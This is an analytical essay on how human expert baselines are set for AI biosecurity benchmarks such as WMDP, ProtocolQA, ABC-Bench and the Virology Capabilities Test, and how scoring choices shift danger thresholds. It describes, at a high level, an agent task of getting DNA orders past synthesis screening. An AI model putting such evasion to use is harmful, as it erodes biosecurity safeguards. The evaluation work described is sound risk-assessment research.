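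Shanghai AI Lab reports no separate scores for the two groups of questions, but a rough calculation shows how much the shortcut questions could affect the comparison with experts. The assumption least favourable to the models is that each got all 405 shortcut questions right. On the other 868, o4-mini would then have scored 82%, Qwen 2.5 7B 61% and Llama 3.1 8B 58%. If the experts did equally well on both groups, they scored 60.5% on the 868. O4-mini would still lead them by more than 20 points, Qwen would be roughly level with them, and Llama would be slightly behind.

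The result reverses if the experts were just as good at spotting the giveaways. If they also got all 405 right, they scored only 42% on the rest, and every model's lead is larger than it looks. People who have sat many exams do pick up such cues. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without the experts' answers to individual questions, and the conclusion about the small models depends on which case it is.

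A model given only the options may recognise four related terms, work out the question and know the answer, so a correct answer does not prove ignorance, either. But points that depend on the list of options are weak evidence of how much help an attacker would get.

Li and colleagues drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, and they accept that a model that memorised the key facts may do as well as one that understands them. This further tilts the comparison with humans in the models' favour, because the two experts worked without outside resources, while the models may have seen the papers behind the questions.

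### Widespread danger or a low line?

Even Qwen 2.5 7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary personal computer, outscored the biology experts. Shanghai AI Lab took such results as a sign that hazardous knowledge could now be widely accessible.

The case for an expert-parity threshold assumes that the tested knowledge is scarce, but Li and colleagues thought much of the knowledge in WMDP was not. A model that matches experts on the test may give non-experts access to the facts in it, but some of those facts were already accessible before language models. Li and colleagues describe their questions on building a biological agent as consisting mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person "can readily obtain through routine online sources". They chose such material on purpose, so that publishing the test would do little harm.

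The small models' other results also suggest that they have not reached expert level. On BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find the error in a protocol, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.3%, against 38.4% for experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option questions in graduate-level science, Llama scored 25.2%, about what guessing would give. Llama is good at recalling the kind of fact that WMDP tests, but with these scores it is not a substitute for a biologist.

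Ho and Berg reach a similar view from reading the questions, many of which remind them of a science quiz. They think WMDP is much less informative about real biological risk than tests of practical virology, and they agree with its creators that low scores are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous.

The evidence suggests fairly clearly that the expert score is too low to serve as a threshold for concern. This does not show that the models are safe, since o4-mini may be dangerous in ways that other tests would reveal.

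Raising the threshold would not fix it. Sixteen of the 21 scores in the biology table lie between 80.7% and 87.7%, so most models would still exceed a threshold of 80%, and a threshold of 85% would separate models whose scores differ by fractions of a point. In their 2026 study of biology benchmarks, Ellison and colleagues, a RAND team that includes Dev, instead used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. This method can show that a question has stopped being useful without an expert baseline.

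WMDP can still be used as its creators intended, to show that a model lacks certain knowledge. A score near 25% would be some reassurance if users cannot retrain the model. Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity material restored the cybersecurity knowledge they had removed, so a low score for a downloadable model may not last. No model in Shanghai AI Lab's report scored close to 25% in biology.

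## LAB-Bench ProtocolQA: what the 79% expert score measured

ProtocolQA, one of the two tests behind Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line for troubleshooting, is closer to laboratory work than WMDP is. A typical question gives a procedure, describes a disappointing result and asks what change would fix it. The experts scored 79.0%, and DeepSeek-R1, the best model in Shanghai AI Lab's report, scored 76.9%.

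ProtocolQA is one of eight parts of LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, an organisation that wants to automate scientific research. In FutureHouse's announcement of the test, Rodriques (2024) called human-level scores on every part necessary but not sufficient for an AI system to be a valuable assistant to scientists. On that view, a model that scores far below 79% on ProtocolQA is probably a poor assistant, but one that scores above 79% isn't necessarily a good one. The announcement doesn't mention weapons or misuse.

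### How the experts took the test

The ProtocolQA experts worked under much looser conditions than the two biologists who answered WMDP from memory. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, describe the ProtocolQA experts as PhD-level. According to Rodriques, they could use any tools they had except AI chat tools. They could also choose "insufficient information" instead of an answer.

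Because test-takers can abstain, one test produces three different scores. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, defines them as follows:

- Accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- Coverage = questions attempted / all questions
- Precision = correct answers / questions attempted

Accuracy is precision multiplied by coverage. Suppose an expert attempts 100 of the 108 public ProtocolQA questions, abstains on the other eight and gets 85 right. Coverage is 92.6%, precision is 85% and accuracy is 78.7%. An evaluator could correctly report this expert's score as either 79% (accuracy) or 85% (precision).

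Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so it penalises caution. In its joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with UK AISI, US AISI adjusted for this by making the models answer every question and crediting human experts with the probability of guessing correctly on each question they had skipped. If every question had four options, the eight abstentions in the example would add two correct answers and raise the expert's accuracy to 80.6%.

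An evaluator who makes models answer every question but compares them with the experts' uncorrected accuracy gives the models a small advantage. Letting models abstain can put them at a disadvantage. When the American institute did so, the models attempted fewer questions than the experts, which lowered their accuracy, although they also had lower precision on the questions they attempted. Shanghai AI Lab's sample ProtocolQA question includes the option to abstain, so some of the models it tested may have lost points by choosing it.

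The experts' effort also affects the baseline. LAB-Bench includes 41 cloning scenarios, which are multi-step problems about how to assemble and copy pieces of DNA. Rodriques expected each to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and the human test-takers often didn't think the scenarios were worth their time. He warned that the human score on them, which Shanghai AI Lab gives as 60%, could be "unreasonably low" for trained molecular biologists. He also thought a human baseline might stop being meaningful for very hard tasks. His warning did not extend to ProtocolQA, whose questions are much easier, so the 79% is probably a better measure of what experts can do than the 60%.

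### Experts with tools, models without

In the original study, FutureHouse let the experts use tools on the four parts of LAB-Bench that call for them, but tested the models without any. Rodriques disclosed this difference and expected models with suitable tools to improve significantly, perhaps to human level in some categories. Shanghai AI Lab repeated the mismatch when it compared models without tools to the published human scores.

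In its test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American institute gave the model a Python interpreter with software packages for handling DNA sequences on the sequence and cloning questions. On the sequence questions, Claude scored significantly below the experts without these tools and slightly above them with the tools. The model, the questions and the expert score were the same, so the tools alone caused the change. On the cloning questions, the tools had no clear effect.

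Even this comparison was only partly matched. US AISI and UK AISI note that giving the models web search, access to the scientific literature and programs with graphical interfaces would probably have raised their scores further and made the comparison with humans fairer.

The mismatch affects ProtocolQA less. Rodriques lists it among the parts that do not require tools, and the American institute gave its models no tools for it because it did not expect the Python packages to help. But the experts may still have benefited from tools. FutureHouse made ProtocolQA by inserting errors into public protocols, so an expert with a browser could look for the original and compare the two versions. The rules Rodriques describes allowed this, and we can't tell from the 79% score how many experts did it.

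A model without web access has to work out the error or remember the original protocol from its training data. A person who found the right page online would get the same mark without doing either. The 79% may therefore overstate how well biologists diagnose a failed experiment by reasoning alone. If so, a model could score below the experts and still be better than them at diagnosis.

### What 108 questions can show

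The public version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If p is the score and n the number of questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.79 × 0.21 / 108) = 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the expert score is therefore 79% ± 8 points, or roughly 71% to 87%. This margin covers the luck involved in which questions the test happens to include, but not the choice of experts.

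The human score may come from a slightly larger set of questions than the public one. FutureHouse withheld 20% of LAB-Bench to check later whether models had memorised the public questions. If it withheld the same share of ProtocolQA, the full set has about 135 questions and the margin of error is ± 7 points.

The models' scores have sampling errors too. The standard error of the gap between a model and the experts is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table applies this formula to the five models that came closest to Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line.

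| | ProtocolQA score (%) | Points behind the experts | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 2.1 | ± 11.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 73.2 | 5.8 | ± 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4 | 9.6 | ± 11.6 |
| o4-mini | 64.8 | 14.2 | ± 11.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 63.9 | 15.1 | ± 11.9 |

By this calculation, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet really were worse than the experts, while the other three models could have been as good. The margins are probably somewhat too wide, because the experts and models answered many of the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for everyone. An evaluator with everyone's answers to each question could compare the two groups more precisely and might find a real gap between Gemini and the experts.

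No such analysis could separate DeepSeek-R1 from the experts. Its score corresponds to 83 correct answers out of 108, and theirs to about 85. The strongest evidence for the experts would be if they correctly answered every question that DeepSeek-R1 did, plus two more. But if the two sides were equally good, two disagreements would both favour the same side half the time. With independent sets of questions, each side would need about 3,000 for a 2.1-point gap to exceed its margin of error.

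The sampling error also affects the yellow line. ProtocolQA makes up half of the line, so an error of 7.7 points in the experts' score moves it by 3.8 points. The line of 41.3% could be between about 37.5% and 45.1%, and the upper end is just above o4-mini's safety score of 45.05%. Shanghai AI Lab's finding that no model crossed the line is therefore less certain than the published decimals make it look, even before one considers elicitation.

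The cloning comparison is even weaker. Only 33 of the 41 scenarios are public, and a score of 60% on 33 questions has a 95% margin of error of ±17 points. The best models in Shanghai AI Lab's report scored 45.5%, about five questions behind the experts, a gap too small to show that the experts were better. Running each question three times, as the lab did, does not make up for having so few questions.

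### Is finding inserted errors a dangerous skill?

Ho and Berg doubt that evaluators can learn much about weapons from a high ProtocolQA score, however precisely they measure it. They point out that FutureHouse did not build LAB-Bench to measure dangerous skills, and that its questions draw on published information about biology in general. They also think it unclear how closely the test's artificial errors resemble the mistakes people make in laboratories. Someone planning an attack could also look up the correct public protocol and would not need to find an error that exists only in the test's copy.

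The last objection is hard to answer if ProtocolQA is treated only as a test of repairing corrupted protocols, but it is weaker if the skill of concern is troubleshooting. An experiment can fail even when the written instructions are correct, for example because a beginner misunderstood a step or used a spoiled reagent. The original protocol doesn't identify the mistake. Finding it requires reasoning back from a poor result to the step that could have caused it, as ProtocolQA questions also require. Novices usually lack this skill, and a model that has it could help them.

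Some evidence suggests that internet access does not close this gap. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices LAB-Bench questions and found that those with language models did better than those with only the internet. Novices with models averaged 42.2%, while the best model alone scored 60.5%, so the novices did not make full use of the models. The study supports the general claim that novices lack research skills that models can partly supply, but it involved no laboratory work, and its single score for LAB-Bench does not isolate troubleshooting.

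LAB-Bench's subject matter is general, but US AISI and UK AISI single out its protocol, cloning and sequence questions as potentially relevant to biological risk because they cover core laboratory tasks. Someone growing a dangerous organism would face many of the same technical problems as someone growing a harmless one. But the institutes acknowledge that their test did not measure help with unequivocally dangerous activities. They recommend further evaluation once a model reaches the expert baseline, ideally with people doing laboratory work.

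Other researchers have tried a test design that does not rely on artificial errors. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) groups ProtocolQA with tests that introduce a critical mistake and ask the model to identify the responsible step. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' requests to an AI agent, BenchBench-Protocol instead takes its tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols. Models answer in their own words and are graded with a weighted rubric. These tasks are closer to laboratory practice, although scientists may have made some of the changes to suit a new purpose rather than to correct an error.

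Ho and Berg's criticism weakens the case for using 79% as a danger threshold more than the case for running the test. As with WMDP, a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot find an obvious error in a written protocol is unlikely to help much with a subtler failure in the lab.

### The successor test has no new expert score

By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench largely saturated. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models have since passed the human score on the cloning scenarios, but they repeat the warning about how that score came about. Their new version of the benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks and largely replaces multiple choice with answers that models must produce themselves. OpenAI had already written its own open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

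The new troubleshooting part, ProtocolQA2, has 125 questions. It uses longer and more complex protocols, and models sometimes have to find the error in a complete document. Some of the protocols are unpublished, which makes the answers harder to look up. The errors are still artificial. Experts change a detail so that the experiment would clearly fail, describe the failure and ask for its cause. Real failures are often less clear-cut and may have more than one cause.

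Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench across the task families they share. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open-ended answers and more realistic tasks, though their comparison doesn't separate the two. In a later run reported in Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, GPT-5.2 scored about 45% on ProtocolQA2 with tools, compared with 42% in the closest matching run from the original paper. The margin of error is about nine points, so the new test is no more precise than the old one. Newer models may score higher.

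GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the new cloning questions on biosecurity grounds, which lowered its score. The set has only 14 questions, fewer than half as many as the public LAB-Bench set, so one answer changes the score by seven points.

Laurent and colleagues compare models' scores with one another and with the models' scores on LAB-Bench, but their main results include no new human scores. GPT-5.2's 45% on ProtocolQA2 could be higher or lower than what biologists would score. The old 79% doesn't show which, because the experts earned it on multiple-choice questions about simpler protocols.

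## OpenAI and SecureBio: new expert scores for harder tests

When OpenAI removed the answer options from ProtocolQA, the published expert score of 79% no longer applied, so the company tested 19 scientists on the new version. They did much worse, and OpenAI now uses 54% as its threshold for concern. It also collected expert scores for two tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and SecureBio paid biologists to attempt computer-based tasks designed for AI agents. In each case the evaluators had to pick one number to represent experts whose scores varied widely, and that choice often determined whether a model had outscored the experts.

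### ProtocolQA without answer options

OpenAI first used ProtocolQA in its multiple-choice form. Its *o1 system card*, a September 2024 report on the abilities and safety tests of a preview version of its o1 reasoning model, reports that the final o1-preview scored 81% on the 108 public questions, two percentage points above the published expert score. Each model answered every question 32 times, and OpenAI scored its most common answer.

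OpenAI then rewrote the 108 questions as open-ended ones, so test-takers have to write a fix instead of choosing one. The *o1 system card* for the full model (December 2024) reports that 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience took this version, and their median score was 42%.

Guessing explains little of the drop from 79%. If every question had four options, correcting for blind guesses would lower the old score to (0.79 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 72%, which leaves 30 points unexplained. Answer options can also help scientists recognise the right fix when they would never have thought of it themselves. The two groups of experts may also have differed in skill, time or access to reference material. Grading matters too, because a strict grader can reject an answer that a colleague in the laboratory would find useful. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight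 LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark models' written answers.

The models' scores fell even further than the experts'. In OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from January 2025, o3-mini scored 23% on the open-ended version, about the same as o1 and o1-preview. o1-preview was two points ahead of the experts on the multiple-choice version but roughly 20 points behind the median expert on the open-ended one. An evaluator's conclusion about whether models had caught up with experts at troubleshooting would therefore have depended on which version they used.

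Other comparisons from the same period were just as inconsistent. OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare models' long answers about biological threats with answers from human experts. It took the human answers from the three that had scored highest in an earlier study. A version of o1 without safety measures won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy. So o1 did better than good experts on this test, but it scored well below ordinary experts on open-ended ProtocolQA. o3-mini matched the published expert score of 38.4% on BioLP-Bench but got about half the median scientist's score on open-ended ProtocolQA, although the two tests have similar formats.

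### Median, 80th percentile or consensus

OpenAI's description of the 54% has changed. In December 2024, OpenAI compared its models with a median of 42% and a "consensus" of 57%. In the o3-mini card a month later, OpenAI gave the same median and number of scientists but put the consensus at 54%. By August 2025, Wallace and colleagues were calling 54% the accuracy of the 80th-percentile expert, and OpenAI still does.

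An 80th-percentile expert is someone who did better than 80% of the group, so roughly the fourth best of 19. A consensus score is the score that the group's most common answer to each question would earn, and it may not match any individual's score. The newer label, 80th percentile, seems more plausible for an open-ended test, because 19 people rarely write the same answer, which makes it hard to identify the most common one. The 57% may have been a copying error, since it is also the median expert's score on another test in the same card, but regrading could also explain the change.

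The label matters more when a model scores close to one of the candidate thresholds, as a recent one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, which the company calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed, scored 41.36% on open-ended ProtocolQA. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound of 45.37% by counting every refusal as correct. The median scientist scored 42%, so Astra is either just below the median or more than three points above it, depending on how refusals are counted. Both of Astra's scores are below 54%, the figure OpenAI uses, so the company places Astra below the threshold.

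The test has only 108 questions, so Astra's score has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. The test therefore can't show whether Astra is better or worse than the median scientist. Astra's unadjusted score is 12.6 points below the 54% threshold, more than chance would usually produce in one test, but its adjusted score is only 8.6 points below.

The median expert score makes sense as an early warning, because a model that passes it does better than half of the specialists. The 80th percentile suits a developer who wants strong evidence that a model could replace one of the better people in a laboratory. But OpenAI uses the test to judge whether a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and that criterion gives no reason to choose the 80th percentile (the fourth-best of 19 scientists) over the median (the tenth-best).

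### Tacit knowledge and the majority answer

OpenAI uses a true consensus score for its test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. It built the test with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. The test has 60 unpublished questions with four options each. Some cover facts that a person would normally get from colleagues in the field, and others cover details known only to people who have tried the procedure.

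Across its system cards, OpenAI gives three expert scores for this test:

| Expert baseline | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Median expert | 57 |
| 80th-percentile expert | 63 |
| Consensus (most common answer to each question) | 80 |

The consensus is much higher because experts' mistakes partly cancel out. Those who know an answer all choose the same option, while those who don't are spread over several. Suppose that each expert has a 65% chance of being right on 48 of the 60 questions. On the other 12, most experts share a misconception and each has only a 25% chance. The average expert then scores

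0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 25% = 57%

In a large enough group, the most common answer will be right on nearly all of the 48 questions and wrong on the 12, so the consensus score will be about 80%. These probabilities are invented to illustrate how people who typically score 57% can reach 80% as a group. If experts' mistakes were independent, the consensus of a large group would be close to 100%, so the real experts probably shared some wrong beliefs.

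A consensus score is roughly what an expert might get after polling all the others. It is a reasonable standard for a model meant to replace a team, but a very demanding one for a model that might replace a single adviser. A model can outscore four out of five experts on this test and still fall 17 points short of the threshold.

By January 2025, OpenAI had found that every model in the comparison except the finished o3-mini beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none reached the consensus score. A version of o3-mini without safety measures scored highest, at 68%. The older GPT-4o had already scored 66.7% by majority vote in tests that OpenAI published in September 2024. If the company had used the 80th percentile as its threshold here, as it does on its other troubleshooting tests, almost all of these models would have crossed it.

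In February 2025, OpenAI was still rating its models' biological and chemical risk as Medium, the level below High. That rating covered the system described in OpenAI's *deep research*, which does research by browsing the internet. But OpenAI warned that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. A lower threshold on one test might not have changed the overall rating, since OpenAI considered several kinds of evidence.

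Pooling answers helps less when they all come from the same model. Wallace and colleagues had copies of a model answer each tacit-knowledge question independently and took the most popular choice, but adding more copies did not raise the score further. Biologists who have worked on different things can each know something the others don't, while copies of a model tend to have the same gaps. A consensus among experts is therefore a different standard from a consensus among one model's attempts, although OpenAI has used "consensus" for both.

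Refusals complicate the comparison further. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, a score of 63.33%, which is almost exactly the 80th-percentile expert's score. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, Astra's score rose to 90%, above the 80% threshold. This adjustment generously assumes Astra knew the answers to all 16 questions it refused or evaded. But Astra got 38 of the other 44 right, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16 right and scored 86%. It needed only ten of them to reach 80%, so OpenAI's conclusion is probably correct unless those 16 questions were much harder than the ones Astra answered.

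### Troubleshooting unpublished protocols

ProtocolQA uses published protocols, so Wallace and colleagues blocked some websites during testing to stop models from looking up the originals. Blocking websites can't stop a model from using protocols it has already memorized, so they built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that weren't available online. If a scientist had adapted a protocol from a publication, at least several steps had to differ significantly from the published version.

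Scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, and the researchers kept 52 after other experts checked them. For each one, a scientist wrote three open-ended questions about an error in carrying out a step and the failed result. The errors involve physical technique more than those in ProtocolQA do, so they are closer to the mistakes of a beginner who follows correct instructions badly.

Twelve other PhD scientists answered 52 questions, one per protocol. Wallace and colleagues tested models on the same questions and used the 80th-percentile expert's score as the indicator. That score was 36.4%, according to OpenAI, compared with 54% for the 80th-percentile expert on open-ended ProtocolQA. The gap suggests that the new test is considerably harder, although the two groups of experts were different. Ranking at the 80th percentile within a group does not imply any particular level of reliability,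 since this expert got almost two thirds of the questions wrong.

A high percentile from a small group is an unstable threshold. Among 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so one strong or weak participant can move it. If an evaluator recruits 12 experts at random, there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that none belongs to the top fifth of the profession, in which case even the group's best score would be below the true 80th percentile. With 19 experts, the chance is 1.4%.

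The small number of questions adds uncertainty. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct. If we treat the two 52-question scores as independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about ±19 points, which is larger than Astra's unadjusted lead of 12 points. The real margin is probably narrower because the experts and models answered the same questions. The adjusted lead of 27 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

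Expert scores also informed OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as possible through further training. It fell furthest below their expert baselines at debugging protocols, so they created extra training examples for that skill, but the retrained model still scored below the experts. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released version scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained version passed an approximate expert baseline of 20%. The researchers concluded that the release added little risk, based mainly on comparisons with OpenAI's o3 and other open models.

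### ABC-Bench: biology tasks for AI agents

A model that can answer questions about laboratory work may be unable to do any of it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at SecureBio, tested AI agents, which are models that can run code, search the web and use other software over many steps. It set three tasks. In one, the agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join together. In another, it tries to get such fragments past the checks that DNA synthesis companies use to spot dangerous orders. In the third, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join the fragments.

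For the human baseline, the team recruited biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python experience. They received $200 per task, had up to five hours for each and could use the internet but no AI. They worked 175 hours in total. Eight models attempted each task ten times. Solutions earned partial credit for each criterion they met.

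| Task | Number of experts | Experts' average | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Evading order screening | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. But their scores exclude refusals, and three models refused every attempt at the screening task. A fourth refused about 90%, too many for a meaningful score, so the conclusion about that task is based on the other four models.

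The experts' scores varied widely around their averages. Liu and colleagues also report what share of the experts each model beat, which is enough to work out most of the experts' scores on the fragment task. Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.75 and beat 58% of the 12 experts, or seven people. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.76 and beat 92%, or 11 people. Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75. The remaining expert must have scored 1.00, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score and still beat only 11 of the 12. Those five scores add up to about 4.0. The 12 experts averaged 0.33, so all their scores together also add up to about 4.0, and the other seven experts must have scored close to zero.

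The median expert scored about zero on this task, so a model could outperform that expert by meeting almost any of the criteria. The average of 0.33 doesn't describe anyone in the group, since one expert solved the task, four mostly solved it and seven got almost nothing right. Percentiles are also unstable here, because Kimi's and Qwen's scores differed by only 0.01, yet one was at the 58th percentile and the other at the 92nd. Expert scores on the screening task were similarly split. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.39, far above the experts' average of 0.22, but six of the 13 experts did better.

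Many qualified biologists failed, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that turning each task into a coding problem may have held them back. A biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand instead of writing a program. Several submissions contained programming errors despite the experience requirement. The researchers corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring, but left logical errors in place.

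Experts and agents submitted their answers differently, which probably widened the gap. On the fragment task, the experts had to submit a program that would produce suitable fragments for any DNA sequence. The agents submitted finished fragments for a particular sequence, so they could check and repair them first. An expert who understood the biology but made one serious coding error could lose all credit. Because partial credit was available, the seven scores near zero seem more likely to reflect failed programs than ignorance of a standard technique. Liu and colleagues also found errors in biological reasoning, so coding was not the only cause.

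The experts had the advantage of an earlier version of the instructions, which gave more hints about the biology and the method. But the researchers suspect that the experts would have done better with feedback on their first task, because they might then have spent less time on background research and more on checking their work. The researchers recommend that future studies let experts use their usual tools.

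The coding objection weakens the claim that models know more molecular biology than these experts. It does less to weaken the claim that models can do the tasks, which doesn't depend on the human scores. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a real laboratory robot. A person loaded the programs and passed error messages back to the model without fixing anything. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly, which is better evidence of practical ability than a comparison with people who struggled to write code.

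### A model that outscored every expert

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ran the newer one on four question-based tests. OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2 |
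| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with selected high-concern pathogens | 64.7 |
| World Class Bio | Rare, highly specialised knowledge | 53.2 |

SecureBio placed the model at the 100th percentile on all four tests, above every expert who had taken them except one specialist, who had answered only two questions on World Class Bio. With the filter off, the model refused almost nothing on these tests, so SecureBio's handling of refusals made little difference to the model's scores.

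SecureBio often gave experts only some of the questions, so their scores were often based on different questions. Scores on a few questions also vary a lot by chance, as the two-question specialist shows. Luck tends to inflate the highest score in a group, yet the model still beat nearly all of the highest scores, which makes the overall result more convincing. On these tests, it makes little difference whether an evaluator sets the threshold at the median, the 80th percentile or even the best expert's score.

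Percentiles can't distinguish between models that have reached the 100th percentile, even if a later model scores 20 points higher. SecureBio therefore also compared GPT-5.5 with other models, and found that it set a record on the virology test but scored below three earlier OpenAI models on World Class Bio.

GPT-5.5 outperformed the median expert on ABC-Bench, as other leading models had, but did not set a record on any task. SecureBio noted the model's strong biological reasoning but also simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in submitted code. The ABC-Bench team had corrected mistakes of this kind for its human experts.

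SecureBio based its judgement of the risk on conversations with the models as well as the expert scores. Three of its PhD scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. They found the models often discussed dangerous topics in general terms but withheld practical details, which SecureBio thought would probably limit the benefit to novices. Experienced people might gain more, because they could use high-level research advice. SecureBio did not systematically test how easily a determined user could get around the refusals, so its reassurance about novices applies more to the model's usual behaviour than to its underlying knowledge.

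### Expert percentiles in OpenAI's 2026 decisions

OpenAI still used expert scores when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It uses four tests to help decide whether a model reaches the High level for biological and chemical risk, and each test has a threshold based on human performance. OpenAI calls these indicative thresholds.

| Test | Threshold (%) | Expert statistic | Astra (%) | Astra, refusals counted as correct (%) |
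|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 80th percentile | 55.78 | 63.11 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54 | 80th percentile | 41.36 | 45.37 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | Consensus | 63.33 | 90.00 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 80th percentile | 48.44 | 63.46 |

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. It added that laboratory trials with people might eventually change this. Expert percentiles therefore still contribute to the decision, alongside red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory trials.

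The count of three passed thresholds depends on choices unrelated to Astra's ability. Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra would have passed only two. With the adjustment and the median scientist's 42% as the threshold for ProtocolQA, it would have passed all four. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be close to saturation. That would leave the virology test, where Astra scored far above the threshold, and ProtocolQA, where it scored below. A different count might not have changed the safeguards, because OpenAI had been treating some of its models as High since 2025.

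OpenAI has largely stopped using experts' test scores for Critical, the level above High. Critical covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. In the four current tests, models predict the results of biological experiments, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for the three new tests, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the protein test, it set the threshold at 0.60, where 1 means perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. The surveyed experts helped decide what score would cause concern, whereas the 19 scientists who took the ProtocolQA test did not have to make that judgement.

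## Grok 4: beating experts who score 22% and 38%

A model can outscore experts on a test and still get most questions wrong if the experts did badly too. In August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* described the model's performance as "superhuman" at finding problems in biological protocols and virology experiments. The experts had scored 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, the protocol test, and 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

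| | Experts (%) | Grok 4, API version (%) | Grok 4, web version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4 | 47 | 44 |
| VCT | 22.1 | 60 | 71 |

Businesses reach the API version through a programming interface, while consumers use the web version. xAI removed the safeguards from both before testing them.

### Why virologists score 22%

SecureBio developed VCT with the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, of which 322 remained after review. The virologists SecureBio recruited had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, averaging just under six years.

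The conditions for the human baseline were generous. Virologists answered questions in areas they had named as their own expertise, and AI Frontiers adds that they had not helped to write or review those questions. Ho and Berg note that the virologists could also use the internet. The two biologists behind the WMDP score had neither advantage. But internet access may have helped the virologists less than expected, because SecureBio had discarded questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

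Much of the explanation for the low score lies in the marking. VCT uses multiple-response questions, in which any number of the listed statements may be right. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a revised version of the test, gives the formula. If Sᵢ is the set of right statements in question i, Ŝᵢ is the set that the test-taker selects and N is the number of questions, then

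accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

The term 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ] equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Someone who selects one wrong statement or misses one right statement scores 0 on the question.

Suppose a virologist judges each of five statements with 75% accuracy, and a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The chance of getting the whole question right is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In the revised version, questions have between four and ten statements, and the number matters a great deal:

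| Accuracy on each statement | Score with 4 statements (%) | Score with 5 statements (%) | Score with 10 statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (blind guessing) | 6 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| 90% | 66 | 59 | 35 |

A score of 22% is therefore well above what guessing would give, whereas on WMDP's four-option questions it would be slightly below.

The calculation also works in reverse. If every question had five statements, the experts' 22.1% would correspond to 74% accuracy on each statement (the fifth root of 0.221), and Grok 4's 60% would correspond to 90%. Grok 4's score is almost three times the experts', but its accuracy on each statement would be about 1.2 times theirs. The difference is still large, because the experts would get 26 of every 100 statements wrong and Grok 4 would get ten wrong.

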